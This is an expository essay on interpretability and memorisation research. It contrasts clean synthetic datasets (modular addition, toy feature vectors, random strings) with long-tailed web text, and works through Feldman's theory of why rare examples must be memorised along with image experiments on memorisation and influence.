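# Clean synthetic data and the long tail of natural data in the study of neural networks

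## What synthetic datasets leave out of natural data

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes those numbers, example by example, until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers have to work it out from the parameters and the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes for a given input). Much of what they have found comes from small networks and artificial data, which they generated from a rule they chose. Large language models, by contrast, train mostly on text that people have put on the web. A few kinds of example are very common in that text, and the rest form a long tail of a great many rare kinds that together make up a large share of the whole.

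Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that patterns in the training data shape a model's internal structure, and that this structure governs its behaviour on new inputs. If they are right, the difference between synthetic and natural data matters, because a finding about memorisation, or about how a network packs information into its neurons, could hold for one but not the other.

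### Three clean datasets and a web corpus

The first dataset is clock arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours. Each example is the sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 112, minus 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 30% of the table, about 3,800 sums, and tested it on the rest. They then worked out the full procedure it had learned. The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the rotations and reads off the answer.

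In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks on lists of numbers. Each position in the list stands for one feature, roughly a property that an input may or may not have. The entry is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, all features are equally likely to be present and none depends on any other. The network must compress the list into a narrow layer, for instance 400 features into 30 dimensions, and then reconstruct it.

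Random strings have the least structure of any synthetic data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) generated strings of 64 tokens (the units of text a language model reads, usually words or pieces of words), picking each token independently at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power 11, each token carries 11 bits of information and each string carries 704. The strings share no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

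All three are clean synthetic distributions, meaning artificial data generated by a known rule, usually with equally frequent cases, independent features and no errors. FineWeb, by contrast, is a natural dataset. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), it began as 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) gives its size as more than 18.5 trillion tokens. Its makers filtered the pages and removed duplicates, but no one can write down the rule that generated the text.

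### Frequency, overlap, noise and coverage

In the table of additions, every sum appears exactly once, whereas word frequencies in a text roughly follow Zipf's law. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) gives the simplest form of the law, in which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If the most common word occurs 60,000 times, the second occurs about 30,000 times, the tenth 6,000 times, and the 60,000th once. More generally, a Zipf distribution lets the frequency fall as 1/k to some power, where k is the rank. Berman and Stapleton note that the fit is loose at both ends, with the top few words more common than the law predicts and the rarest ones irregular. Words that each make up less than 1 in 50,000 of the text together account for 20 to 30% of typical English newswire, according to *Using Single Layer Networks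 for Discrete, Sequential Data*. The frequencies of longer sequences are even more uneven. *The Pile* (2021) found about 40 billion different 13-word sequences in Common Crawl, and the most common, a row of dashes, occurred 11 million times.

Natural properties overlap in ways that the toy feature vectors leave out. In the toy vectors, knowing that feature 7 is active gives no information about feature 8. Natural properties are correlated, as when a page that mentions Paris also mentions France. They are also nested. Every spaniel is a dog, so a feature for dogs applies wherever a feature for spaniels does. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, point out that the synthetic data researchers use to test interpretability methods typically lack this kind of hierarchy.

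*ExplainerPFN* (2026) compares 500 synthetic tabular datasets from one generator with 11 real ones from a standard public collection. The average correlation between columns was 0.14 in the synthetic sets and 0.27 in the real ones, and the average skew was 0.9 and 2.3, respectively. With one generator and so few real tables, these figures only illustrate the direction of the gap. In text, tokens also depend on other tokens in the sequence. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) counts repeats across 50 million tokens and reports many exact ones in Wikipedia and two web corpora, even of sequences 20 tokens long. In the random strings of Morris and colleagues, such repeats effectively never occur, because the chance that two given stretches of 20 tokens match is 1 in 2 to the power 220.

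Noise in natural data includes two separate problems. A page may be wrong (it gives Sydney as the capital of Australia), so the model trains on a false answer. Or the text may be correct but allow more than one next word. For example, "she put the letter in the" could continue with "envelope", "drawer" or "bin". Modular addition has neither problem. Web text also contains strings that nobody wrote as language. For *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten corpora. In C4, a web corpus with 365 million documents and 154 billion tokens, they found a run of ten question marks 9 million times. They also found leftover page formatting and stock phrases from blog software. About half the documents in another corpus, RedPajama, were duplicates. These figures don't measure how often web pages are wrong, which is much harder to count.

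Random strings are unusual because the next token is as uncertain as possible, yet the data contain no mistakes and the uncertainty is exactly 11 bits per token. Morris and colleagues had no such figure for FineWeb text, so they had to use another language model in place of the true distribution. In one version, they used a larger and better model.

Coverage is how much of the space of possible cases training reaches. Nanda and colleagues withheld 70% of the addition table, but each number from 0 to 112 still appears as the first addend in about 34 training sums, and the network went through the whole training set 40,000 times. So no test question contains an unfamiliar part. Natural text contains many unfamiliar parts, and Zipf's law gives a rough idea of how many. In the earlier example of a text whose most common word occurs 60,000 times, about 60,000/n words occur at least n times, so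 about 60,000/n − 60,000/(n+1) occur exactly n times. By this formula, 30,000 words occur once, 10,000 occur twice and 5,000 occur three times. *Types, Tokens, and Hapaxes* (2019) derives that, for an ideal Zipf distribution, the share of the vocabulary with exactly n occurrences is 1/n − 1/(n+1), so half of all the different words occur once. More text does not solve this, because it brings in new rare words along with more copies of the old ones. A kind of example that occurs exactly once in the training set is called a singleton, and under certain assumptions, a learner provably must memorise singletons to reach the best accuracy.

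A dataset can have some of these four properties without the others. Random strings have equal token frequencies but extremely poor coverage, because there are 2^704 possible strings and practically every training string appears only once. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson built an artificial dataset that departs from the clean pattern in other ways. Its points fall into clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and a tree of hidden variables inside each cluster determines the correct answers, so the categories are nested while the answers stay exact. Their procedure starts a new cluster with probability 1/3 at each step, so about three in five clusters contain only one point.

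| Dataset | Frequencies | Overlap | Noise | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | equal | every number pairs with every number | none | every number seen often, 70% of pairs withheld |
| Toy feature vectors | equal | features independent | none | every feature seen often |
| Random token strings | equal | tokens independent | no errors, next token unpredictable | every token seen often, almost no string twice |
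| Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson's clusters | power law | nested categories | none | many clusters with one point |
| Web text | roughly Zipfian | correlated and nested | mistakes, ambiguity, debris | many words and phrases seen once or never |

The label "synthetic" is therefore too coarse to explain a result. If a finding changes between random strings and FineWeb, any one or more of the four differences could be responsible.

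### Features, neurons and memorisation

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the network's activations. If the activations were a position on a map, French text might move the position north and a mention of a dog might move it east, so a French text about a dog would move it northeast. Elhage and colleagues list features that researchers have found in real networks, including curves in images and particular famous people. They say a satisfactory definition is hard to give, but they lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

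A neuron here is one coordinate of the map. It is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties, such as French text and dogs. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons in large language models seem to rarely match a single clean feature.

In superposition, a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but five features can share it if their directions point to the corners of a pentagon. Each direction then lies partly along its neighbours, so a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. This interference can add error or occasionally help. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because a feature's neighbours are then usually inactive.

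*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which has two features and a single neuron. French raises the neuron's value by one and a dog lowers it by one, so a positive value means French, a negative value means a dog, and zero means neither. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature occurs independently in 1 input out of 100, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. This low rate depends heavily on the features being independent. If dogs came up only in French texts, the two would cancel every time a dog appeared, or once in 100 inputs.

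Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose neuron A responds only to French and neuron B only to dogs. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes neuron A carry French minus dog and neuron B carry French plus dog (each divided by the square root of two), so both neurons become polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, and both features can be recovered exactly, since A plus B gives French and B minus A gives dog, up to a constant factor. The network has two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the feature directions rather than by the neurons. Superposition does imply polysemantic neurons, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But a count of polysemantic neurons is not enough by itself to establish that a layer has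 more features than neurons.

Memorisation is what a model retains about particular training examples beyond what it has learned about the general rule. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that answers the question "What is 2 to the power 100?" with the correct 31 digits. The model may have stored that line from its training data, or it may be able to multiply. A model that completes a stranger's phone number, however, must have stored the number. Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits. Another common measure, the memorisation score, is how much more likely a model is to get an example right when that example was in its training set than when it was not.

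The sparse autoencoder is the main tool for finding features that aren't known in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. On language models, it recovers many features that people can interpret. But Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson describe a complication that purely sparse data would not produce. When researchers enlarge the autoencoder, it adds new features and also splits coarse features into finer ones, as if "dog" were replaced by "spaniel" and "terrier". They take this as a sign that the features of language models are nested.

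### Why researchers use clean data

Researchers use synthetic data mainly because they know the right answer. Elhage and colleagues made their feature vectors because nobody has the true list of features, the ground truth, for a natural dataset. Without that list, it is hard to tell whether a tool for finding features has worked. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of the usual tests. When researchers plant the features themselves, they can compare the recovered directions with the true ones. Knowing the answer also helped with the other two datasets. Nanda and colleagues could check their account of the addition network against every possible input, and Morris and colleagues could measure storage in bits because they knew how many bits the training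 data contained.

Clean data also let a researcher change one cause at a time. Elhage and colleagues could make features rarer while holding their number and importance fixed, and they began with identical features because that case has fewer variables and is easier to reason about. A researcher cannot vary rarity alone in a web corpus, because a rare word is likely to come with an unusual topic and kind of page. A comparison of rare and common words therefore reflects many other differences too.

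The runs also take little compute. For one of their diagrams, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at every point and discarded the worst. Morris and colleagues trained each of their random-string models, which had 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on a single GPU and used five random seeds for every dataset size, whereas nobody trains a frontier language model five times to check whether a result is stable.

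Despite these advantages, results from synthetic data may not carry over to natural data. Elhage and colleagues called their choice of evenly spread feature values arbitrary, adding that a power law would also be very natural. Of their results as a whole, they wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *ExplainerPFN* provides a small example of failed transfer. Its method, which estimates how much each column of a table matters to a prediction, performed more consistently on synthetic tests than on real tables. The paper attributes this partly to the synthetic data's lack of skew and different pattern of correlations.

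The evidence includes proofs about what heavy-tailed data require of any learner, and experiments on artificial data, some of which add a single natural property. It also includes measurements on natural images and text, where the ground truth is mostly missing, and semi-synthetic datasets, which combine natural text or natural statistics with parts that the researcher controls and knows.

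## Why rare examples have to be memorised: the theory

Image and text classifiers often get 95 to 100% of their training examples right but only 50 to 80% of new ones. Large datasets contain mislabelled and odd examples, so a network with near-perfect training accuracy must have memorised many labels that don't follow from any general pattern. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proved that when the data have a long tail, a learner that doesn't memorise such labels loses accuracy on new data. The textbook view, by contrast, is that this memorisation is overfitting and that regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model simple) should prevent it.

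### Feldman's model

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, or kinds. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide into species, and each species divides into close-ups, birds in foliage and birds against the sky. In the simplest version of the model, each of the N kinds is a single point with a single correct label.

The frequencies come from a prior, which is a list of possible values such as the Zipf frequencies. Each kind gets a value picked at random from the list, and the values are then rescaled to sum to 1. The learning algorithm may be given the list, but not which kinds are rare. The correct labels come from a separate random draw. The algorithm takes n labelled samples and returns a classifier, whose error is the chance of mislabelling a new sample, averaged over all these random choices. Feldman compares this error with the lowest that any algorithm could reach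 from the same samples, rather than with zero, because no algorithm can reliably label kinds that are missing from its samples.

The memorisation score comes from the same paper. For a learning algorithm A, a training set S and its i-th example, with input x and label y, Feldman defines it as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[prediction on x is y, after training on S] − Pr[prediction on x is y, after training on S without example i]

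The probabilities reflect the randomness of training. Suppose a network labels a certain photo of a kiwi "bird" in 95 of 100 training runs that include the photo, and in 15 of 100 runs that leave it out. The score is the difference, 0.80. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised if its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5. An ordinary photo of a robin might score 0.01, since the network can learn the label from the other robins. The average score over the training set is practically equal to the gap between training and test accuracy, so a large gap implies a lot of memorisation.

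Fitting an example only means getting it right after training. The network fits both photos, but it has memorised only the kiwi.

### The cost of an unfitted singleton

For singletons, Feldman's main theorem gives

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the frequency one should expect of a kind after seeing it exactly once in n samples:

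τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

The formula applies Bayes' rule, with averages taken over the possible frequencies α of a kind. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1), because it must appear in one of n places and be absent from the other n − 1. τ₁ is the average of α weighted by this probability (the factor n cancels). High frequencies get almost no weight, because a kind that frequent would have appeared many times.

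The proof sums the error over all kinds, multiplying the chance that the classifier mislabels each kind by that kind's expected frequency given the data. Because Feldman draws labels and frequencies independently, every kind seen once has the same expected frequency, τ₁. A learner can bring the error on these kinds to zero by repeating the label it saw, so each one it gets wrong adds τ₁ to the error. The full theorem has a similar term for kinds seen twice, three times and so on. On unseen kinds, the learner can only make its best guess.

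A dataset can have many singletons and still have a small τ₁. Feldman shows that τ₁ is around 1/n when a sizeable share of the data comes from kinds with frequencies near 1/n, and that it can be negligible when there are no such kinds. The random token strings of Morris and colleagues are an extreme case. Nearly all of them are singletons, but storing them does not improve accuracy on new strings, because new strings almost never match old ones.

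### Three distributions with 50,000 samples

Take 50,000 samples from 1,000 equally common kinds. Each kind has probability 0.001 and should appear about 50 times. The expected number of singletons is

1,000 × 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.999^49,999 ≈ 50,000 × 2 × 10⁻²² ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

which is practically none.

Now take 100,000 kinds under a Zipf distribution with exponent 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,000 is 12.09, so the k-th most common kind has probability 1/(12.09k) and an expected count of 50,000/(12.09k), or 4,136/k. The top kind should appear 4,136 times, the 4,136th once and the last 0.04 times. A kind with a small probability and an expected count of c appears exactly once with probability close to c × e^(−c). Adding this up over all 100,000 kinds gives:

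| Rank of kind | Expected singletons | Share of future draws from those singletons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 13 | 0.1% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,800 | 5.3% |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 8,140 | 2.5% |
| All | 10,960 | 7.9% |

About 11,000 kinds are singletons, meaning they appear once in the sample, and together they account for about 8% of future draws. Dividing 0.079 by 10,960 gives τ₁ ≈ 0.0000072, or 0.36/n. That is an average frequency of 1 in 138,000, well below the 1 in 50,000 suggested by one appearance in 50,000 samples. Most singletons are very rare kinds that happened to turn up. This calculation uses the Zipf list directly and skips the random draw from it, a shortcut Feldman also takes in a numerical example. With 50,000 kinds instead of 100,000, the same calculation gives the values he reports: singletons make up 17% of the sample, and τ₁ is 0.47/n.

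If there are ten equally likely labels and the label of one kind gives no information about the label of another, a learner that guesses on singletons gets 90% of them wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to its error. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 20%, because 22% of future draws come from kinds that never appeared in training, and it can only guess their labels.

That 22% is also the share of singletons, items that occur exactly once, in the sample (10,960 out of 50,000). The Good–Turing method uses this share to estimate the probability that the next draw is something new. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound for this estimate, which for 50,000 samples is 2.3 percentage points with probability at least 95%.

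Many kinds can appear only once in a sample even when all kinds are equally common. In a third case, with 100,000 equally common kinds, each has an expected count of 0.5, and the expected number of singletons is 50,000 × 0.99999^49,999, or about 30,300. The singleton kinds make up 30% of future draws, nearly four times the share in the Zipf case. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proves its main results for equally common kinds. When there are as many samples as kinds, about 1/e of the samples, or 37%, are singletons.

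The first dataset avoided the problem of singletons because its samples covered the kinds well. Brown and colleagues note that singletons disappear once the sample size reaches the order of N log N for N equally common kinds. For 100,000 such kinds, 2.3 million samples leave an expected 0.0002 singletons. A long tail takes many more samples to cover. The same number of samples from the Zipf distribution would still leave about 10,600 singletons, because the rarest kind turns up only once in 1.2 million draws on average. Those kinds would matter less by then, since together they would make up about 1% of future draws.

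A shared rule also removes the need to memorise, even when coverage is poor. If each sum in the addition table of Nanda and colleagues counts as a kind, every training sum is a singleton and 70% of the kinds never appear in training, which looks far worse than the Zipf case. The network still gets the missing sums right because it has learned addition. Feldman's inequality holds, since a learner that got the training sums wrong would have a higher error, but the learner can fit those sums without memorising them because the other sums already determine each answer.

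*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) divides facts in text the same way, following earlier work on hallucination. Systematic facts follow from a rule, while arbitrary facts, such as the publication of *The Shining* in 1977, can be learned only from data that contains them. Clean tasks such as modular addition consist entirely of systematic facts.

### Useful, useless and mislabelled singletons

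In the Zipf table, the 2,800 singletons from the middle ranks account for about two thirds of the benefit of memorising, and the 8,140 from the bottom ranks for less than a third. A learner with limited storage should ideally keep the first group and drop most of the second. But every example in both groups appeared exactly once, so the learner cannot tell them apart and has to keep the outliers to avoid losing the merely uncommon kinds.

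Feldman describes a more extreme distribution. Half the data come from n/2 kinds with frequency 1/n, and the other half from n²/2 kinds with frequency 1/n². In 50,000 samples, about 9,200 kinds from the first group and 25,000 from the second appear exactly once. The 9,200 account for 18% of future draws, and the 25,000 together account for about 1 in 100,000. An algorithm given the true frequencies could ignore the second group while losing almost no accuracy, but one given only the prior cannot tell which group a kind that appears once belongs to.

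Mislabelled examples get fitted for a similar reason. If 50 photos show the same kind of bird and one has the wrong label, a learner can detect the mistake from the other 49, and memorising the wrong label would do harm. A learner can likewise use the rule for addition to detect a wrong sum in an addition table. A singleton has no similar examples to check it against, so the best policy is to trust its label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other.

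Suppose noise replaces 20% of labels with one of the ten classes chosen at random. A label is then correct with probability 0.82, since a random replacement is right a tenth of the time, and each of the nine wrong classes has probability 0.02. Feldman's extension to noisy labels multiplies the error from not fitting a singleton by at least the margin between these two probabilities, here 0.80. In the Zipf example, guessing on singletons now adds 5.7 percentage points of error instead of 7.1. The best learner still fits all 11,000 singletons, although about 2,000 of the labels it stores are wrong. It can't do better by leaving some out, because it can't identify the wrong ones.

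A limit on memorisation therefore also hurts some groups more than others. Feldman calculates how much accuracy is lost by capping every memorisation score at 0.5, with ten classes and 5,000 kinds under a Zipf distribution. The cap lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with 50,000 samples and about 3.5 with 10,000. If a dataset contains two groups of these sizes, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single training example changes the result much, imposes such a cap.

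### Composing features seen once

In Feldman's model, memorising a singleton helps only with later examples of the same kind. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) ask in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* whether a model can also combine rare things it has memorised separately.

The theory covers a linear model. Each input is a long list of features. Feature i is present with probability p_i, independently of the others, and takes the value +1 or −1 when present. The probabilities fall as a power of the feature's rank, so a few features are common and most are rare. The target is a weighted sum of the features, possibly with random noise, and the learner has to find the weights. There are far more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit equally well. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

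The main step of the proof resembles solving simultaneous equations by substitution. Many training examples contain only common features, and together they determine the common weights, say 2 for feature A and −1 for feature B. Another example contains A, B and a rare feature R, all with value +1, and its target is 4. R must then have weight 3, even though it appeared only once. Another example contains A and a rare feature S, also with value +1, and its target is 7, so S has weight 5. The model then predicts 8 for a new input containing only R and S, without having seen the pair. A thousand features, each seen once, form 499,500 such pairs.

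This works only if most examples contain at most one rare feature. If R and S had appeared only in the same example, the data would have determined the sum of their weights but not each weight. Zhou and colleagues prove that, without noise, the model recovers the common weights exactly, as well as the weights of nearly all rare features that appear in the training data. With noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on inputs that combine t features seen once is roughly σ² × t, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the full theorem, because the noise in each feature's one training example carries over into every later combination.

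The proofs don't cover the ordinary Zipf's law for words, which has an exponent of about 1. They require frequencies to fall more steeply, with an exponent above 1 without noise and above 2 with noise, so that rare features seldom occur together. Simulations suggest that composition gets harder in the ordinary Zipf case. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, Zhou and colleagues found higher errors at an exponent of 1, both on ordinary inputs and on new combinations.

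They then tested neural networks on handwritten digits. Each of the 32,000 training inputs consisted of three images of digits, and the network had to give their sum. The counts fell from 77,435 for zeros to 955 for eights, which fits a power law with an exponent of about 2. The number of nines varied between runs. Each test input contained at least one new image of a nine, usually in a combination of digits absent from training. Three of the networks passed each image separately through the same image-recognition network and combined the results at the end, and all three did well. A fourth, called Cross-channel, mixed the three images from its first layer, as if they were the colour channels of one picture, and did much worse.

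To test memorisation directly, Zhou and colleagues added ten handwritten characters from other alphabets. Each had an arbitrary value from 0 to 9 and appeared in exactly one training input. Each test input contained two of these characters, a combination that never appeared in training. They compared training without regularisation to training with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that kept the networks from memorising fully.

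| Network | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate images, outputs added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate images, linear layer on top | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate images, two layers on top | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Cross-channel | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Training loss stayed below 0.06 in every case, so low training loss alone did not predict which networks could combine the characters. Cross-channel also memorised its training data in the first column, but this did not help it combine them. Memorisation seems to help composition only in a network that stores each part separately.

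The experiment is narrower than it may seem. The first three designs already break the input into the right parts, and finding those parts is most of the difficulty with natural data. The test also reused the training images of the ten characters, so it measured whether a network could recombine stored items, not whether it could recognise a new drawing of a rare character. The test with nines did use new drawings. Strong weight decay also affects more than a network's memorisation. Zhou and colleagues point out that memorisation can hurt composition when a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to occur alongside an unrelated one.

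### How far the assumptions carry over

The more general version of Feldman's model treats each kind as a cloud of possible inputs with one shared label, and assumes that the clouds do not overlap. The theory also requires what Feldman calls coupling, which means that a learner that stores one photo of a kiwi becomes more likely to recognise other kiwis. If coupling is weak, ignoring a singleton adds proportionally less error. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, coupling is complete when the clouds are far enough apart. Feldman also proves coupling for certain linear classifiers, under conditions on the data. In his example of data that meet these conditions, the number of dimensions is about the square of the number of samples, which would be 2.5 billion for 50,000 samples. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and coupling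 in real neural networks remains a plausible but unproved assumption. He and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory's predictions on image datasets.

He replies that a small amount of overlap changes the result only slightly, and that the basic argument still holds with more overlap, because seeing one example of a kind still raises that kind's expected frequency. He gives no theorem for this general case. It is also unclear how to count kinds in natural data, since he says they depend on the learner's own representation and need not match human categories.

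For this reason, the number of examples in a class is a poor guide to the number of singletons. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment on a long-tailed version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the researchers suppressed memorisation, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, and the effect on larger classes was mixed. Even a class of 80 photos could consist largely of views that appear once or twice, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

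Some critics think the theory should not start from frequency. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) instead defines the tail by atypicality, so an oddly drawn digit 3 belongs to it however many 3s there are. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that current theory does not distinguish valid but unusual examples from plain errors, although a developer would want to keep the unusual examples and suppress the errors.

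Feldman's model implies that a learner can't tell useful singletons from useless ones, because a singleton gives no information beyond its one appearance. Natural data contain other clues. For example, a run of ten question marks looks like junk even to a reader who has never seen it before. Li and colleagues describe a proposal to separate valid rare examples from outliers partly by how much different trained models disagree about them. If such clues work, a learner could skip some useless singletons, and the theory overstates how many it has to memorise. I expect this to matter more for obvious junk than for a plausible but false date.

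The theory also covers only classification, where the learner stores a label and not the whole example. Brown and colleagues extend it to a simple version of text prediction. Each kind of example has its own string of random bits. A training example gives its kind and the beginning of that kind's string, cut off at a random point. The learner is later shown the string cut off at a different point and has to predict the next bit. Since it cannot know where that cut will fall, it needs to remember every bit it has seen. For strings of 1,000 bits, a training example contains about 500 bits on average, and a learner close to the best possible accuracy has to store nearly all of them.

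Brown and colleagues also study a task in which examples of the same kind share fixed values at a few positions of a long bit string, and the remaining bits are random. When a learner sees only one example of a kind, it can't tell the fixed positions from the random ones, so it has to store a large share of both. In experiments on such artificial data, they queried trained classifiers and recovered, on average, more than 97% of the bits of examples that were the only one of their kind.

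The amount a learner must memorise falls gradually as it sees more examples of the same kind. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) measure how many bits a model keeps about its training examples beyond what it has learned about the distribution. In a task with bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions, a learner with one example of a cluster must keep on the order of d such bits, and a learner with n examples must keep on the order of d/n. In the task with fixed and random positions, the required number of bits falls about fourfold with each further example. Learners therefore need to memorise examples of kinds they have seen a few times, as well as singletons.

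Feldman and colleagues argue that this applies to language models because predicting the next token is a classification task, and because models group contexts with similar meanings into clusters whose sizes have a long tail. The analogy is reasonable, but the proofs cover the simple clusters, not text. For models that generate statements, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the share of facts seen exactly once to estimate the share that are missing from the training data, and that the model therefore could not have learned.

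The assumption about transfer between rare kinds affects the numbers most. In the Zipf example, ignoring singletons lowers accuracy by 7 points if nothing else in the data helps predict their labels. Feldman's model allows labels to be related, which makes the drop smaller. If the other examples let a learner guess 70% of singleton labels correctly instead of 10%, the drop is 2.4 points. Brown and colleagues also assume that kinds are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without this assumption, provided that examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner cannot tell which is which.

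## Memorisation measured in natural images and text

Feldman's theory assumes that a network that stores one rare photo becomes more likely to recognise others of the same kind. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this on three image collections. They measured the memorisation score of each training example, and also its influence, which is how much it raises accuracy on a particular test example. For training example i and a test example j, with input x′ and label y′, the influence is

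infl(A, S, i, j) = Pr[prediction on x′ is y′, after training on S] − Pr[prediction on x′ is y′, after training on S without example i]

Suppose networks recognise a test photo of a kiwi in 70 of 100 training runs that include a particular training photo of a kiwi, and in 30 of 100 runs that omit it. The influence of the training photo on the test photo is then 0.40. A training example's memorisation score is its influence on itself.

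### Training thousands of networks on random subsets

Leaving out one image at a time would take far too many training runs. Estimating one image's score to within about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 runs without that image, or 5 million runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so every network counts as a run with each image in its subset and a run without each of the others.

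They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, each image is in about 2,800 training subsets and missing from about 1,200, so the standard error of its score is at most 0.017. Each network was trained on only 70% of the data, so it lacked some of the images that resemble the one being scored. This probably makes the scores somewhat higher than they would be for the full dataset.

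Influence functions require less computation than retraining because they use the shape of the loss function to estimate the effect of removing an example. In *SoK*, a review of research on memorisation, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) prefer retraining when there is enough computing power, because influence functions often estimate the true effect poorly in deep networks.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for high-influence pairs, in which a training image with a memorisation score of at least 0.25 raises accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15.

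| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly memorised training images | small share | 36% (score above 0.25) | 32% (score of 0.3 or more) |
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Share of test images in such pairs | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Of those, test images with only one strong influence | 31 of 33 | 774 of 888 | 1,298 of 1,462 |

Removing the highly memorised 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. So the memorised images contribute more to accuracy than average, even though many of them are mislabelled or ambiguous. However, the difference is only 0.8 points, and it doesn't show whether each image improves accuracy on images similar to it.

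In an experiment on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed only the training images in high-influence pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in those pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. This matches Feldman's model, in which memorising a singleton helps with later examples of its own kind and with little else. Part of the result follows from how they chose the images, since the removed images had the largest estimated effect on those same test images. A fresh test set would contain matches for other memorised images, so removing these ones would probably reduce accuracy less.

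Some of the pairs are also artefacts of how people collected the photos. Influences above 0.4 almost always come from near-duplicates or from photos taken in the same session. More than 80% of the influences are below 0.4, and most of those pairs show similar-looking objects in unrelated photos.

At most 1,015 of the 18,099 highly memorised CIFAR-100 images, or 5.6%, had a strong effect on any test image. A long tail would produce a low share like this even if every memorised image were useful for some future photo, because the test set has only 10,000 images. In the earlier Zipf example with 100,000 kinds, the average singleton belonged to a kind with a frequency of 1 in 138,000, so a test set of 10,000 would contain a match for about 7% of singletons. Nobody knows how many kinds CIFAR-100 contains, so the closeness of the two figures is partly luck.

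MNIST is the nearly clean case. It has about 6,000 training images per digit, compared with 500 per class in CIFAR-100, and one handwritten 3 looks much like another. This resembles the example with 1,000 equally common kinds, where singletons practically never occurred. Feldman and Zhang included MNIST to show that memorisation matters much less when the data vary little and each class has many examples. But the comparison with CIFAR-100 is not controlled, because the two datasets differ in variety, examples per class and difficulty, and Feldman and Zhang used a different network for MNIST.

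They also tried a shortcut, in which they trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained. The frozen layers had already been trained on every image and its label, and their representations of unusual images were close to those of ordinary images in the same class. Most of the memorisation therefore takes place in the layers before the last, which produce the network's representation of the image.

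### Documents that a model learns from one copy

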